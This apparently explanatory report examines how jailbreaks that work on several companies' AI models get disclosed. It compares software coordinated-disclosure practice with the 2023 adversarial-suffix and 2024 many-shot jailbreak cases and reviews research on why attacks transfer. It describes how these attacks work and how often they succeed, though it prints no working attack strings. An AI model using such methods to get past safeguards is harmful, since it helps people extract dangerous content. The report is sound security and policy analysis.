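# Coordinating disclosure when one attack works on several companies' AI models

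## Jailbreaks and coordinated disclosure

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as explaining how to make a chemical weapon. Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies. Whoever finds one of these has to decide which companies to tell, in what order, and how much to publish afterwards. Software security has long handled such decisions through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the people who can fix the flaw, and the public learns of it after an agreed period.

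*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the reporting options in August 2026 for a researcher whose attack could draw chemical weapons advice from the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). OpenAI and Anthropic each paid for reports through a bounty programme, but researchers had to apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which left it unclear whether they could tell the other companies. Google excluded jailbreaks from its programme for security flaws and relied on feedback buttons inside the product, which leave no room to describe a method. SpaceXAI provided an email address, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply after writing to it about a serious jailbreak in October 2025. A hacking jailbreak would have been easier to report to Anthropic, which had recently opened a channel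 for cyber jailbreaks of one model, Claude Fable 5. Anyone could use that channel without signing a non-disclosure agreement and remain free to tell other companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account is not neutral, because they are campaigning for an independent centre to receive such reports and one of them is the disappointed reporter. But Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, ran into the same problem while designing a common reporting form. AI researchers asked them more than once where to report flaws that involved several developers. The answer was often several places, each with its own form. The forms in the twelve reporting systems they surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to contact every affected company separately.

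### Safeguards, jailbreaks and the models they work on

A vendor is a company that develops or hosts a model and can change its safeguards. It has three main kinds of safeguard to choose from, and a jailbreak may have to get past all three. Training makes the model likely to refuse certain requests. A filter is a separate program that checks what the user types or what the model writes, and blocks some of it. A monitor checks for signs of misuse, often across many conversations, so that staff can step in.

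A jailbreak exposes a flaw, which is any condition that lets an AI system violate a safety, security or similar policy. The usual software term, "vulnerability", is narrower. Its accepted definition requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed "flaw" in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* because many problems people report in AI systems, such as bias, do not fit that definition.

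A vendor's options for dealing with a flaw depend partly on where the model runs. Most consumer models run on the company's own computers, where users reach them through a website or a programming interface. The company can then change the model or its filters for everybody at once, without users having to install anything. But, as Cattell and colleagues point out, users cannot see which version they are talking to, and nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem after a repair. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights (the numbers that training produced), and anyone can download them and run a copy. The company can release a better version later, but it cannot alter the copies that other people already hold. Other firms may also host the model for their own customers, which makes them vendors too.

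A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests on one model. A transferable attack is found on one model and also works on others, which in this report means models from different companies. A jailbreak could be universal but not transferable if it unlocked almost any request on one company's chatbot and failed completely on a rival's. Another might transfer across four companies' chatbots but draw out only one narrow kind of answer.

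Authors use "universal" in different senses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave use it for jailbreaks that work across a wide variety of harmful queries, and report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of these in two out of four leading models. Longpre and colleagues use "universal flaws" for flaws that can affect many AI systems at the same time. The difference matters to anyone who receives a report, because the range of requests a jailbreak works on affects how much harm one model could do, while who else needs to know depends on whether it also works on other models.

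### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The fullest public description of the procedure comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and vendors. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as a process in which participants repeatedly ask what they should do about what they know, who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when they have nothing left to do and nobody else needs to be told.

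Disclosure starts when the finder sends the vendor a description of the flaw and whatever the vendor needs to reproduce it. Vendors commonly acknowledge a report within 24 to 48 hours, according to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*. A finder who cannot locate the vendor or gets no answer may take the report to a coordinator instead.

Next, an analyst at the vendor tries to confirm the flaw by reproducing it. If that works, the analyst ranks it against everything else waiting for attention. Some reports go no further because they are too vague to reproduce or describe something the vendor already knows about.

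The vendor then develops and tests a fix. Ideally this is a patch, which changes the code to remove the flaw, but it can also be a workaround or a change of settings. The finder often checks that the fix works.

All this happens under embargo, the period in which those notified keep the finding secret. The embargo starts at first contact and runs while the flaw is being confirmed and repaired. It normally lasts 45 to 90 days. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 45 days, whether or not a patch exists by then. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It defends the deadline by arguing that finders without a responsible route to publication often feel they have no choice but to publish on their own to make the vendor act.

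The embargo ends with an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and how users can get the patch or protect themselves without one. CERT/CC typically shows a draft to the vendor and the finder one to two weeks before publication. The notice usually includes a CVE identifier, the flaw's number in a public catalogue. Users then have to install the patch.

### When many vendors share the flaw

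Coordinating disclosure between one finder and one vendor mostly takes patience and courtesy. It is harder with several vendors, and how much harder depends on how they came to share the flaw. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes two patterns. In a vertical supply chain, many products contain the same faulty component. One vendor fixes the component and the others adopt the fix, as when a fix to a software library passes to Google for Android, then to the phone maker, then to the network carrier. In a horizontal supply chain, many vendors have made the same mistake in their own products, and each has to produce its own fix. CERT/CC considers such cases rare and the harder of the two to coordinate. One of them, a set of flaws found in 2002 in many vendors' versions of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, remains among the most complex it has handled.

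The case of the researcher with four chatbots is closer to the horizontal pattern. Each company trains its own model and runs its own safeguards, so no upstream supplier can fix all four. If another firm has built a product on one of those models, there is also a vertical chain from the model's developer to that firm.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of teams that deal with security incidents, worked with an agency of the US Department of Commerce on guidance for cases of this kind. FIRST produced its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) because the international standards on disclosure dealt mainly with one finder and one vendor. Most of the document lists ways in which disclosure goes wrong, with causes and remedies for each.

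Several of these failures concern what FIRST calls peer vendors, companies at the same level of the supply chain. Its examples show how long a flaw can last when peers do not talk. "Httpoxy", a flaw in the way many web servers pass information to programs, was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered repeatedly, yet nobody investigated how many products it affected until 2016, when an attack was found in use. That investigation produced 14 CVE identifiers. In the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers, one implementation had a defence against a certain attack in 1999. Many others lacked it until the attack was shown to be practical in 2008, although the defence had been discussed on public mailing lists. FIRST attributes such failures partly to vendors not knowing who their peers are, and partly to vendors withholding information for a perceived competitive advantage.

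A finder can cause the same result by reporting to only one vendor. FIRST recommends that the finder, or the vendor that received the report, pass it to a coordinator. Vendors also need to be careful about what they release, because one company's published fix can reveal the same flaw in its competitors' products.

Publishing without warning is uncommon. In an internet survey of about 400 researchers that FIRST cites, 4 per cent followed full public disclosure and 92 per cent followed some form of coordination. But FIRST says a finder might publish before a fix is ready if there are too many vendors to handle. For large cases, it describes a compromise in which the finder or a vendor announces that a flaw exists, names the products and gives a date for the details, without hinting at how to exploit it. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, did this in April 2016, giving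 everyone five days to prepare for a set of fixes for serious flaws.

Cases with more vendors take longer to resolve, which is a reason for a long embargo, but a secret is also more likely to leak when more people know it. CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* recommends considering a shorter embargo for larger cases, because the chance of failure "grows dramatically" with each added party. Someone else may also find the same flaw. In 2014, two parties independently discovered Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, and in the confusion it received two CVE identifiers, one of which was later withdrawn.

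### The coordinator

CERT/CC's *Coordinator* describes a coordinator as a relay or information broker between the other parties. A coordinator is useful largely because it reduces the number of lines of communication. If a finder and four vendors all deal with one another directly, they have ten lines to maintain, and with eight vendors there are 36. If everyone talks to a coordinator instead, the numbers are five and nine.

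CERT/CC is the oldest example. In November 1988 a self-replicating program, the Morris worm, spread through the early internet, and experts at different sites had to improvise a joint response. This led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team on 14 November, according to Communications of the ACM. DARPA (1988), the US military research agency that paid for it, announced the team and its coordination centre that December. It said computer systems had become too varied for any single organisation to maintain the expertise to respond alone. The centre was meant to be a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, and to build a network of contacts among experts, site managers, companies and government.

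CERT/CC's influence rests on those contacts and on its power to publish. The procedure it describes gives it no way to order a vendor to fix anything. It can decline a valid report because it lacks time or because the flaw is minor. When it accepts a report, it has the final say over what appears on its own site, but the finder still owns the information and may publish it at any time. Vendors can submit statements, which CERT/CC will post even if they contradict its own assessment.

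Jailbreaks have already gone through coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two, and lists one as affecting services from eight companies. CERT/CC notified five vendors on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. The first five had 50 days and X had 17. According to the note, various vendors responded and changed their services, but the only vendor statement it includes is from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. The other six entries are marked "unknown", so an outsider cannot tell from them which company changed what. The 2025 case used a channel built for software, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, an announcement of July 2026, still described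 AI as having lacked a formal pathway for reporting flaws and alerting affected vendors.

### What software practice takes for granted

The procedure developed around ordinary programs and relies on four assumptions. The first is that there is an identifiable vendor, meaning a person or organisation that made or maintains the product and can change it. If the vendor has gone out of business or ignores messages, then under the procedure CERT/CC tries to warn the companies that use the product, and publishes anyway.

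Coordinated disclosure also assumes that someone else can test the flaw. A second person who follows the finder's steps either gets the same result or doesn't, and the same steps should fail after the repair. FIRST asks finders for documentation and material that let a vendor verify the report. CERT/CC's list of things that vendors and finders disagree about starts with whether the behaviour is reproducible.

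Coordinated disclosure also requires a fix. CERT/CC defines coordination as sharing information "with the goal of producing a patch which fixes the vulnerability". FIRST also counts a change that only makes the flaw harder to exploit, but in both accounts the vendor ends up with a specific change to give users.

The last assumption is that secrecy is no longer needed after some date. An embargo protects users while they have no defence. Once a patch is out, publication gives them a reason to install it, and each installation makes the flaw less useful to attackers. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline can pass before a patch exists, and CERT/CC accepts that publishing a flaw without a remedy can favour attackers until one exists. It publishes anyway because it expects the deadline to make vendors act and a remedy to follow.

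## How the 2023 adversarial suffix and 2024 many-shot findings were disclosed

Before CERT/CC handled its jailbreak case in 2025, two groups had to decide for themselves whom to warn about an attack that affected several companies. A team led from Carnegie Mellon University published the adversarial suffix attack in July 2023, and Anthropic, itself a vendor, published the many-shot attack in April 2024. Both groups warned some companies before publishing, although nobody had a fix that removed the flaw. They said little about when they gave notice or what the recipients did with it, so this section infers parts of each account.

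### The adversarial suffix, July 2023

The 2023 attack adds text, called a suffix, to the end of a request that a model would normally refuse. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a program to search for these suffixes, much of whose text looks like gibberish. The search required access to a model's weights, so they ran it on two families of small open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco. They then tried the suffixes on models whose weights they could not see.

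Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers, said the team "didn't set out to attack proprietary large language models". According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they first attacked Meta's open chatbot. While they were discussing that result, Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and to the team's surprise it worked. The university's account does not date the discovery, so it is unclear how long the team knew before warning anyone.

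The main test used 388 harmful requests. The table shows how often each closed model complied when the researchers sent the request alone, when they added one suffix, and when they tried up to four suffixes and counted a success if any worked.

| Model | Company | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
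| Claude 1 (Instant) | Anthropic | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The rates are not strictly comparable. For PaLM 2, the researchers checked eight responses to each request and counted a success if any was harmful, so the model had more chances to fail than the others. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the highest success rates against OpenAI's models, 87.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 per cent for GPT-4. OpenAI's high rates may partly reflect the choice of Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

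Claude 2 complied with only about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter on Anthropic's chat website was blocking some requests before the model saw them, and they did not conclude that the model was safe. They got at least one harmful answer from it by preparing the conversation by hand before using the suffix. The automated figures also understate how often a person could get GPT-3.5 to comply. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and the model then complied with nearly all of them.

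The open models were more vulnerable. The attack's success rate was close to 100 per cent on several that the team had not used in the search, but markedly lower on one, ChatGLM-6B.

#### Whom the researchers told

Metz (2023) reported the adversarial suffix finding in the New York Times on Thursday 27 July, the day the paper came out. He wrote that the researchers had disclosed their methods to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week". If the week began on Monday, the companies had at most three days' notice, compared with CERT/CC's standard embargo of 45 days.

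Zou and colleagues describe the recipients in two ways. Early in the paper, they say they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. In the ethics section, they say they disclosed the results to the organisations hosting the large closed models they had studied, which would not include Meta. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit where two of the researchers worked, also lists all four companies in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17*. Most likely, the team told three companies because the attack worked on their closed chatbots, and told Meta because they had attacked its open model, Llama 2. None of these accounts gives the date Meta was notified.

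The paper does not name the developers of the other open models as recipients of a warning, although the team had tested or searched for suffixes on Vicuna, Guanaco, Pythia, Falcon, ChatGLM, MPT and Stable-Vicuna. The reference to companies hosting closed models suggests that the team did not try to reach these developers as a group, but it may have contacted some informally without mentioning it in the paper. The suffixes worked best on open models, and although copies of those models were already in circulation, their developers could have warned users or prepared a better version.

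Google's position was unusual because two of the six authors, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, worked at Google DeepMind and so knew about the work before the week of publication. There is no record of whether anyone working on Google's chatbot, Bard, also knew.

#### What the researchers released, and why

Zou and colleagues released the paper, the program's code and a website with examples. They wrote on the website that they believed it proper to disclose the research "in full", but the paper's discussion quotes only fragments of the suffixes, to limit harm, and they cut detailed dangerous instructions from the sample answers. The website included some exact strings. Metz also printed one and reported that the researchers had withheld others to prevent widespread misuse.

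Withholding particular strings probably gave little protection once the code was public, because anyone with the right hardware and some skill could use it to make more. Zico Kolter, one of the authors, told Metz that a person could quickly produce as many such attacks as they liked.

The team argued for publishing on the grounds that the techniques were simple, had appeared in similar forms before, and that any dedicated group that wanted harmful output from a language model would find them. Handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so the team expected theirs to add little harm "for the time being". They thought the risk would grow as people gave models more freedom to act on their own, and wanted developers to understand the danger before then. According to the university's account, Fredrikson added that learning to mount an attack is often the first step towards a strong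 defence.

The paper's results only partly support the claim that others would soon have found the attack. AutoPrompt, an older automated method, did just as well on Vicuna, succeeding on 98 per cent of requests it had not been prepared for, but on Llama 2 it succeeded on 35 per cent, against 84 per cent for the new method. Zou and colleagues also note that earlier researchers had failed to attack such models reliably with automated searches. The underlying techniques were public, and another team might well have combined them within months, but publication gave everyone a working version at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later page on the website of the AI security company Gray Swan, describes what followed as a "gold rush" of research into both jailbreaking and defence. The company presents the 2023 work as its own, so it has a commercial reason to stress the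 paper's influence.

#### How the companies replied

All three companies that Metz names gave him a statement. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said the company was looking for ways to thwart such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". Hannah Wong of OpenAI said the company appreciated the disclosure and was consistently working to make its models more robust. Elijah Lawal of Google said it had built important guardrails into Bard and would keep improving them. In the quoted statements, no company identified a change it had made in response to the report.

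The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the companies had taken preliminary measures. About a week after the paper's publication, Will Knight reported in WIRED (*A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots*, 2023) that each company had blocked the published exploits, but that new strings still worked on ChatGPT and Bard. The researchers had expected the examples in the paper to stop working, and said it was unclear whether anyone could deal with the underlying problem.

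The notice was short but probably long enough for the companies to block a list of known strings. It is hard to know whether a longer embargo would have produced anything better. Researchers had spent about a decade trying to stop similar attacks on image recognition systems, with little success, and a few more weeks of secrecy would not obviously have changed that. More time might still have let the companies agree on interim filters or check which of their other products were affected.

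### Many-shot jailbreaking, April 2024

The second attack exploits the amount of text a model can read at once, known as its context window. At the beginning of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of a long essay. A year later, some held a million or more. Researchers at Anthropic, with co-authors at several universities and other institutions, found that if an attacker filled this space with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the model tended to do the same. They called this many-shot jailbreaking, where a "shot" is one example.

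Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's own Claude 2.0. On requests involving violence, deception, discrimination and regulated goods, the attack failed completely with five examples and worked consistently with 256. With 256 examples, the success rate ranged from about 40 per cent for violent or hateful answers to 75 per cent for deception, according to Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier*.

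The evidence about other companies' models was narrower. Anil and colleagues compared Claude 2.0 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral's 7B model, using yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers. This shows that the models shared the weakness, but not that they would all have given equally dangerous instructions. Live Science also lists Google's Gemini among the affected models. The paper does not support this, because Anil and colleagues could not run the comparison on Google's models, which did not provide the necessary probabilities.

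The basic attack also required a programming interface, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert a made-up dialogue history. This limited casual misuse but did not stop anyone with developer access.

#### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with length in a regular way. They fitted this formula:

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, n is the number of examples in the prompt, and C, α and K are constants that depend on the model and the task. The left-hand side, which the researchers averaged over many requests, falls towards zero as the harmful answer becomes certain. If K is zero, the relationship is a power law, so each doubling of the number of examples divides the left-hand side by the same factor, 2^α, and the results form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

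The formula helps explain why training was a disappointing defence. C sets how well the model resists at the start, and α sets how quickly that resistance falls as examples are added. Both ordinary safety training and training on shorter versions of the attack raised C but left α largely unchanged, so an attacker could overcome the added resistance with a longer prompt. In a hypothetical case where α is 0.5 and training doubles C, an attacker would need four times as many examples to achieve the same effect.

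That could be enough in practice for a model with a short context window. But Anil and colleagues found that combining the attack with another kind of jailbreak reduced the number of examples it needed, so a limit that looked safe against the attack alone might not stop the combination. They also found that adding a 2023 suffix helped a great deal when the prompt contained no examples, but much less when it contained many.

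"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also found power laws in harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions after seeing worked examples. This suggested that the attack relied on the model's general ability to learn from a prompt, which makes the attack difficult to prevent without making the model less useful. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples, so the researchers feared that more capable models would be easier to attack.

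#### The fall from 61 to 2 per cent

Anil and colleagues tested two defences that change the prompt before the model reads it. They used an attack with 205 examples and requests from the deception category. Adding demonstrations of refusal reduced the attack's success rate from 61 to 54 per cent. Adding warnings before and after the user's text reduced it to 2 per cent, and the pattern was similar for shorter attacks.

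This test covered one defence and one category of request. The researchers had not yet measured whether the warnings made the model worse at legitimate long tasks, and said future work should. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the post that accompanied the paper, says the company had put mitigations on its own systems and was working on more. It does not say whether the method behind the 2 per cent figure was one of them.

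#### What Anthropic said about advance notice

Anthropic published the many-shot findings on 2 April 2024. It wrote that it had briefed other AI developers in advance and had confidentially shared the details with many researchers in academia and at competing companies. In its social media announcement, which co-author Rylan Schaeffer reproduces on his website, the company worded this slightly differently, saying it gave "advance notice of our study to researchers in academia and at other companies".

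A researcher at a rival company may understand the finding but have no authority to change the product, whereas a report to the company's security team starts an internal process. Anthropic may have told both, but it named no recipients and gave no dates. It also did not say whether any rival had reproduced the attack or put a defence in place.

The interval before publication is therefore unknown. The researchers tested a version of GPT-4 released in November 2023, so at least some of the work on rivals' models took place within the five months before publication. That does not show when Anthropic first told anyone, since it could have warned OpenAI before that test or shortly before the post went up.

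Anthropic's decision to tell competitors was consistent with its 2023 *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, in which it called for a disclosure process between developers.

Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing the many-shot findings. It wanted other researchers to help find a fix, since the problem was "not trivial to deal with". It had already told many people about the attack in confidence and wanted to encourage openness about such attacks among developers. It thought someone else would probably discover the attack soon, because the method was very simple, researchers had already studied shorter versions, and long context windows were attracting attention. Finally, it judged that the models of the time did not pose truly catastrophic risks, so it was better to work on jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived.

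The argument that others would have found the attack independently is stronger for many-shot jailbreaking than for the 2023 suffix attack. The suffix attack needed a carefully designed search, and similar searches had failed. Many-shot jailbreaking extended a known technique to longer prompts, and anyone with access to a long context window could have tried it. It was also so simple that describing it gave readers most of what they needed to use it. The researchers had prepared their examples with an unreleased internal model that lacked safety training, but they acknowledged that an open model could also produce such examples.

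### The two disclosures compared

In the table, "documented" means a participant or reporter stated the fact in one of the accounts above. "Inferred" means the fact follows from those statements but doesn't appear in them. "Not stated" marks information missing from those accounts.

| | Adversarial suffix, 2023 | Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Documented: researchers at Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI | Documented: Anthropic, with co-authors elsewhere |
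| Finder's interest | Inferred: academic credit and support for safety research; two authors worked for a company that received notice | Inferred: protecting its own product and reputation, while competing with the other vendors |
| Recipients | Documented: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Not stated: any notice to other open-model developers | Documented: other developers and academics. Not stated: their names |
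| Order | Documented: three companies in the same week. Not stated: who came first, or when Meta heard | Inferred: Anthropic knew first, as the finder. Not stated: the order among the others |
| Interval before publication | Inferred: at most three days for three companies. Not stated: the interval for Meta | Not stated |
| Fix | Documented: companies blocked published strings, but new ones worked | Documented: Anthropic added mitigations; one tested defence cut success from 61% to 2%. Not stated: what rivals changed |
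| Material published | Documented: paper, code, website and some exact strings | Documented: paper and a post explaining the technique |

The finders had different interests, and the team behind the suffix had less reason to wait than a vendor would have had. Academic researchers gain from publishing early, and the team had no product of its own to protect. The Center for AI Safety also used the finding to make a political point, criticising Meta in its newsletter for releasing its model openly and calling for more investment in defences. None of this makes the results less reliable.

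Anthropic had reasons both to wait and to publish. As a vendor, it could start protecting its own customers as soon as its staff understood the attack, while other companies depended on Anthropic to tell them about it. A finder in that position could use the delay for commercial advantage. Judging by its statements, Anthropic did not keep the finding to itself. It also used its own model for the most damaging demonstrations. But without dates, outsiders cannot tell how much of a head start it had.

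Both groups' reasons for publishing also depended on when they wrote. Zou and colleagues argued that publishing would cause little extra harm for the time being. Anil and colleagues wrote that the benefits of disclosure "currently outweigh" the risks, partly because few organisations were using models in areas such as defence and healthcare. Neither argument would justify publishing a working jailbreak for a model that could give real help with a chemical weapon. Someone who found such an attack could still give advance notice, as both groups did, but would need a new argument for releasing the details.

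### What later tests found

The success rates in both papers are out of date, because they describe models from 2023 and vendors have since changed their models and the safeguards around them. Later researchers have continued to use the suffix method, so their results show roughly how well it has worked since.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes still transferred between open models, but success depended on the model, the request and the suffix. Some suffixes worked on many requests and others on few.

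A later test on closed models found much lower success rates than the 2023 paper. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), researchers prepared suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the suffixes succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, suffixes made for a single task succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time, and those made to work across many tasks succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time. Larger Qwen models were more vulnerable, and on two of them the suffixes succeeded about 22 to 30 per cent of the time.

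The later experiment tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads while doing a task for someone else, whereas the 2023 researchers asked chatbots for harmful information. It also started from a different open model. The fall from 46.9 per cent on GPT-4 to below 2 per cent on GPT-5 is therefore not a clean measure of progress, but the results do suggest that a suffix prepared on one company's open model no longer works reliably against other companies' closed models.

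There is less later evidence on many-shot jailbreaking. Anil and colleagues included a check by a separate part of their team, who also tested Claude 2.0 but used different code and a public set of harmful requests. They reached similar conclusions. The paper appeared later in 2024 in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers were still proposing defences two years after the original announcement, including one in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026). This work shows that the attack remained a research problem, but not how well it worked on the commercial models of 2026.

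Broader testing found large differences between companies. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one area of misuse. Random search and expert-guided search both found many on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many as random search. A failure to find a jailbreak does not prove that none exists, and these totals do not isolate the effect of suffixes or long prompts. But they show that a finder in 2026 could not assume that an attack on one leading model would work on the rest.

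No one can say how much the 2023 and 2024 warnings contributed to the stronger results. The companies may have used the warnings to improve their training and filters, or the improvement may have come mostly from other work. Public statements from the time do not describe a specific, lasting change that a later tester could look for.

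## What it means for an attack to transfer between models

A finder with a jailbreak for one company's model needs to know which other companies have the same problem. The answer depends on what "transfer" means, and researchers use the word for at least three things. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), for example, defines it to cover only prompts reused word for word.

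### Three things called transfer

In exact transfer, the same text works unchanged on more than one model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks) break their own rules. One successful attack was a template in which only the harmful task varied. It worked for 45 to 58 per cent of the behaviours tested on three Google models, and for 33 per cent on one model each from Cohere and Meta. Anyone who found that template could have identified three companies to warn by trying it on their models.

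In adapted transfer, the same technique works on another model after some rewording. The *AI Security Leaderboard* gathered jailbreak techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, but rewrote most of them before use, in the expectation that the published wording would do worse because companies block exact texts that circulate widely. It took the underlying mechanism to be what carried over. A finder who tries only one wording may therefore leave out of the disclosure a company that has blocked only that wording.

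A shared weakness is a broader category still, because the attacks that exploit it may look nothing alike. Many-shot jailbreaking exploited models' ability to learn from a prompt, whatever examples the attacker put in it, so every company whose models accepted long prompts had reason to want a warning. That included Google, whose models were not in the finders' comparison. A notification list based on a shared weakness can therefore include vendors whose models nobody has tested, as well as those whose models failed a test for exact transfer.

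### Why attacks transfer

Researchers have proposed four main causes of transfer: similar internal representations, similar training data, a shared base model and similar safety training. These causes are hard to separate. For instance, two products built on the same base model share most of their training data and probably process text in much the same way.

A model's internal representations are the numbers it computes as it reads a text. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compares these representations across 20 open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, the 100 others with the closest representations. They counted two models as similar if these sets of neighbours largely agreed. They also ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model,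 with ten answers to each, and checked how well an attack's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another.

The prediction worked better for similar models. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer on this measure, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so being different from other models did not protect a model. The measure captures how predictable success is, but not what share of attacks carry over, which limits its use here.

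Angell and colleagues then tested whether they could create transfer by changing the training data. They took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The two models became more alike, and attacks prepared on the newly trained model worked better on the one it had imitated. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect. The result also makes it more plausible that the 2023 suffixes worked well against OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

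*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* looks at what happens inside a model during a successful attack, using 10,000 suffixes prepared for each model. The suffixes that transferred were mainly those that pushed the model's internal state strongly away from the pattern associated with refusing.

The evidence on whether a shared base model helps attacks transfer is mixed. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports tests on several base models, each with five versions that had received further training. Attacks made on a version's own base worked significantly better than attacks made on an unrelated one. But Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used a search program to make jailbreak images in a study of more than 40 open models that read both images and text.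 The images always worked on the model they targeted but hardly ever on any other, even when the two models contained the same language model. An image made to defeat eight models at once defeated all eight but failed on the models outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues got partial transfer between nearly identical models. When models shared a starting point and had overlapping training data, an image made for one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the target. Further training of the same model eroded the effect. These results cover images made by one method, and the researchers did not claim that transferable image attacks were impossible. Still, a finder who knows only that two products share a language model cannot conclude that an attack on one will work on the other.

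Similar safety training has the weakest support. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the 2023 suffix method on 13 open models. Some had learned to refuse by imitating examples, while others had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on some of the models trained by imitation but did not, on average, increase harmful answers from three of the preference-trained models.

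Meade and colleagues found that suffixes made on one preference-trained model did not consistently work on another, even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. This is evidence against the idea that similar safety training causes transfer, but it is not conclusive, because these models were so resistant that some suffixes failed even on the model they were made for. The result does suggest that safety training matters mostly because it makes a target harder to attack, regardless of which model the attack was developed on.

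Whether an attack transfers also depends on its strength. After the 2025 agent competition, the organisers took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work widely, while the weaker models were vulnerable to attacks that had worked on almost any other model. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, also tended to have similar weaknesses.

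Models from the same family may not keep sharing the same weaknesses. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the weaknesses of three Anthropic models barely overlapped. Opus 4.8 failed mostly on technical requests, Fable 5.1 on subjects such as psychological manipulation, and Fable 5 on misinformation. Comparing the subjects on which each model failed is a different test from trying one model's attacks on another, so the study does not directly contradict the competition's result.

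### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models

In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI security non-profit in Berkeley, California, published the largest recent comparison of jailbreaks across companies' models. Its head, Adam Gleave, is also campaigning with Barton-Cooper for an independent reporting centre, and evidence that safeguards differ between companies supports their case. The comparison's methodology is detailed enough for readers to check most of its claims.

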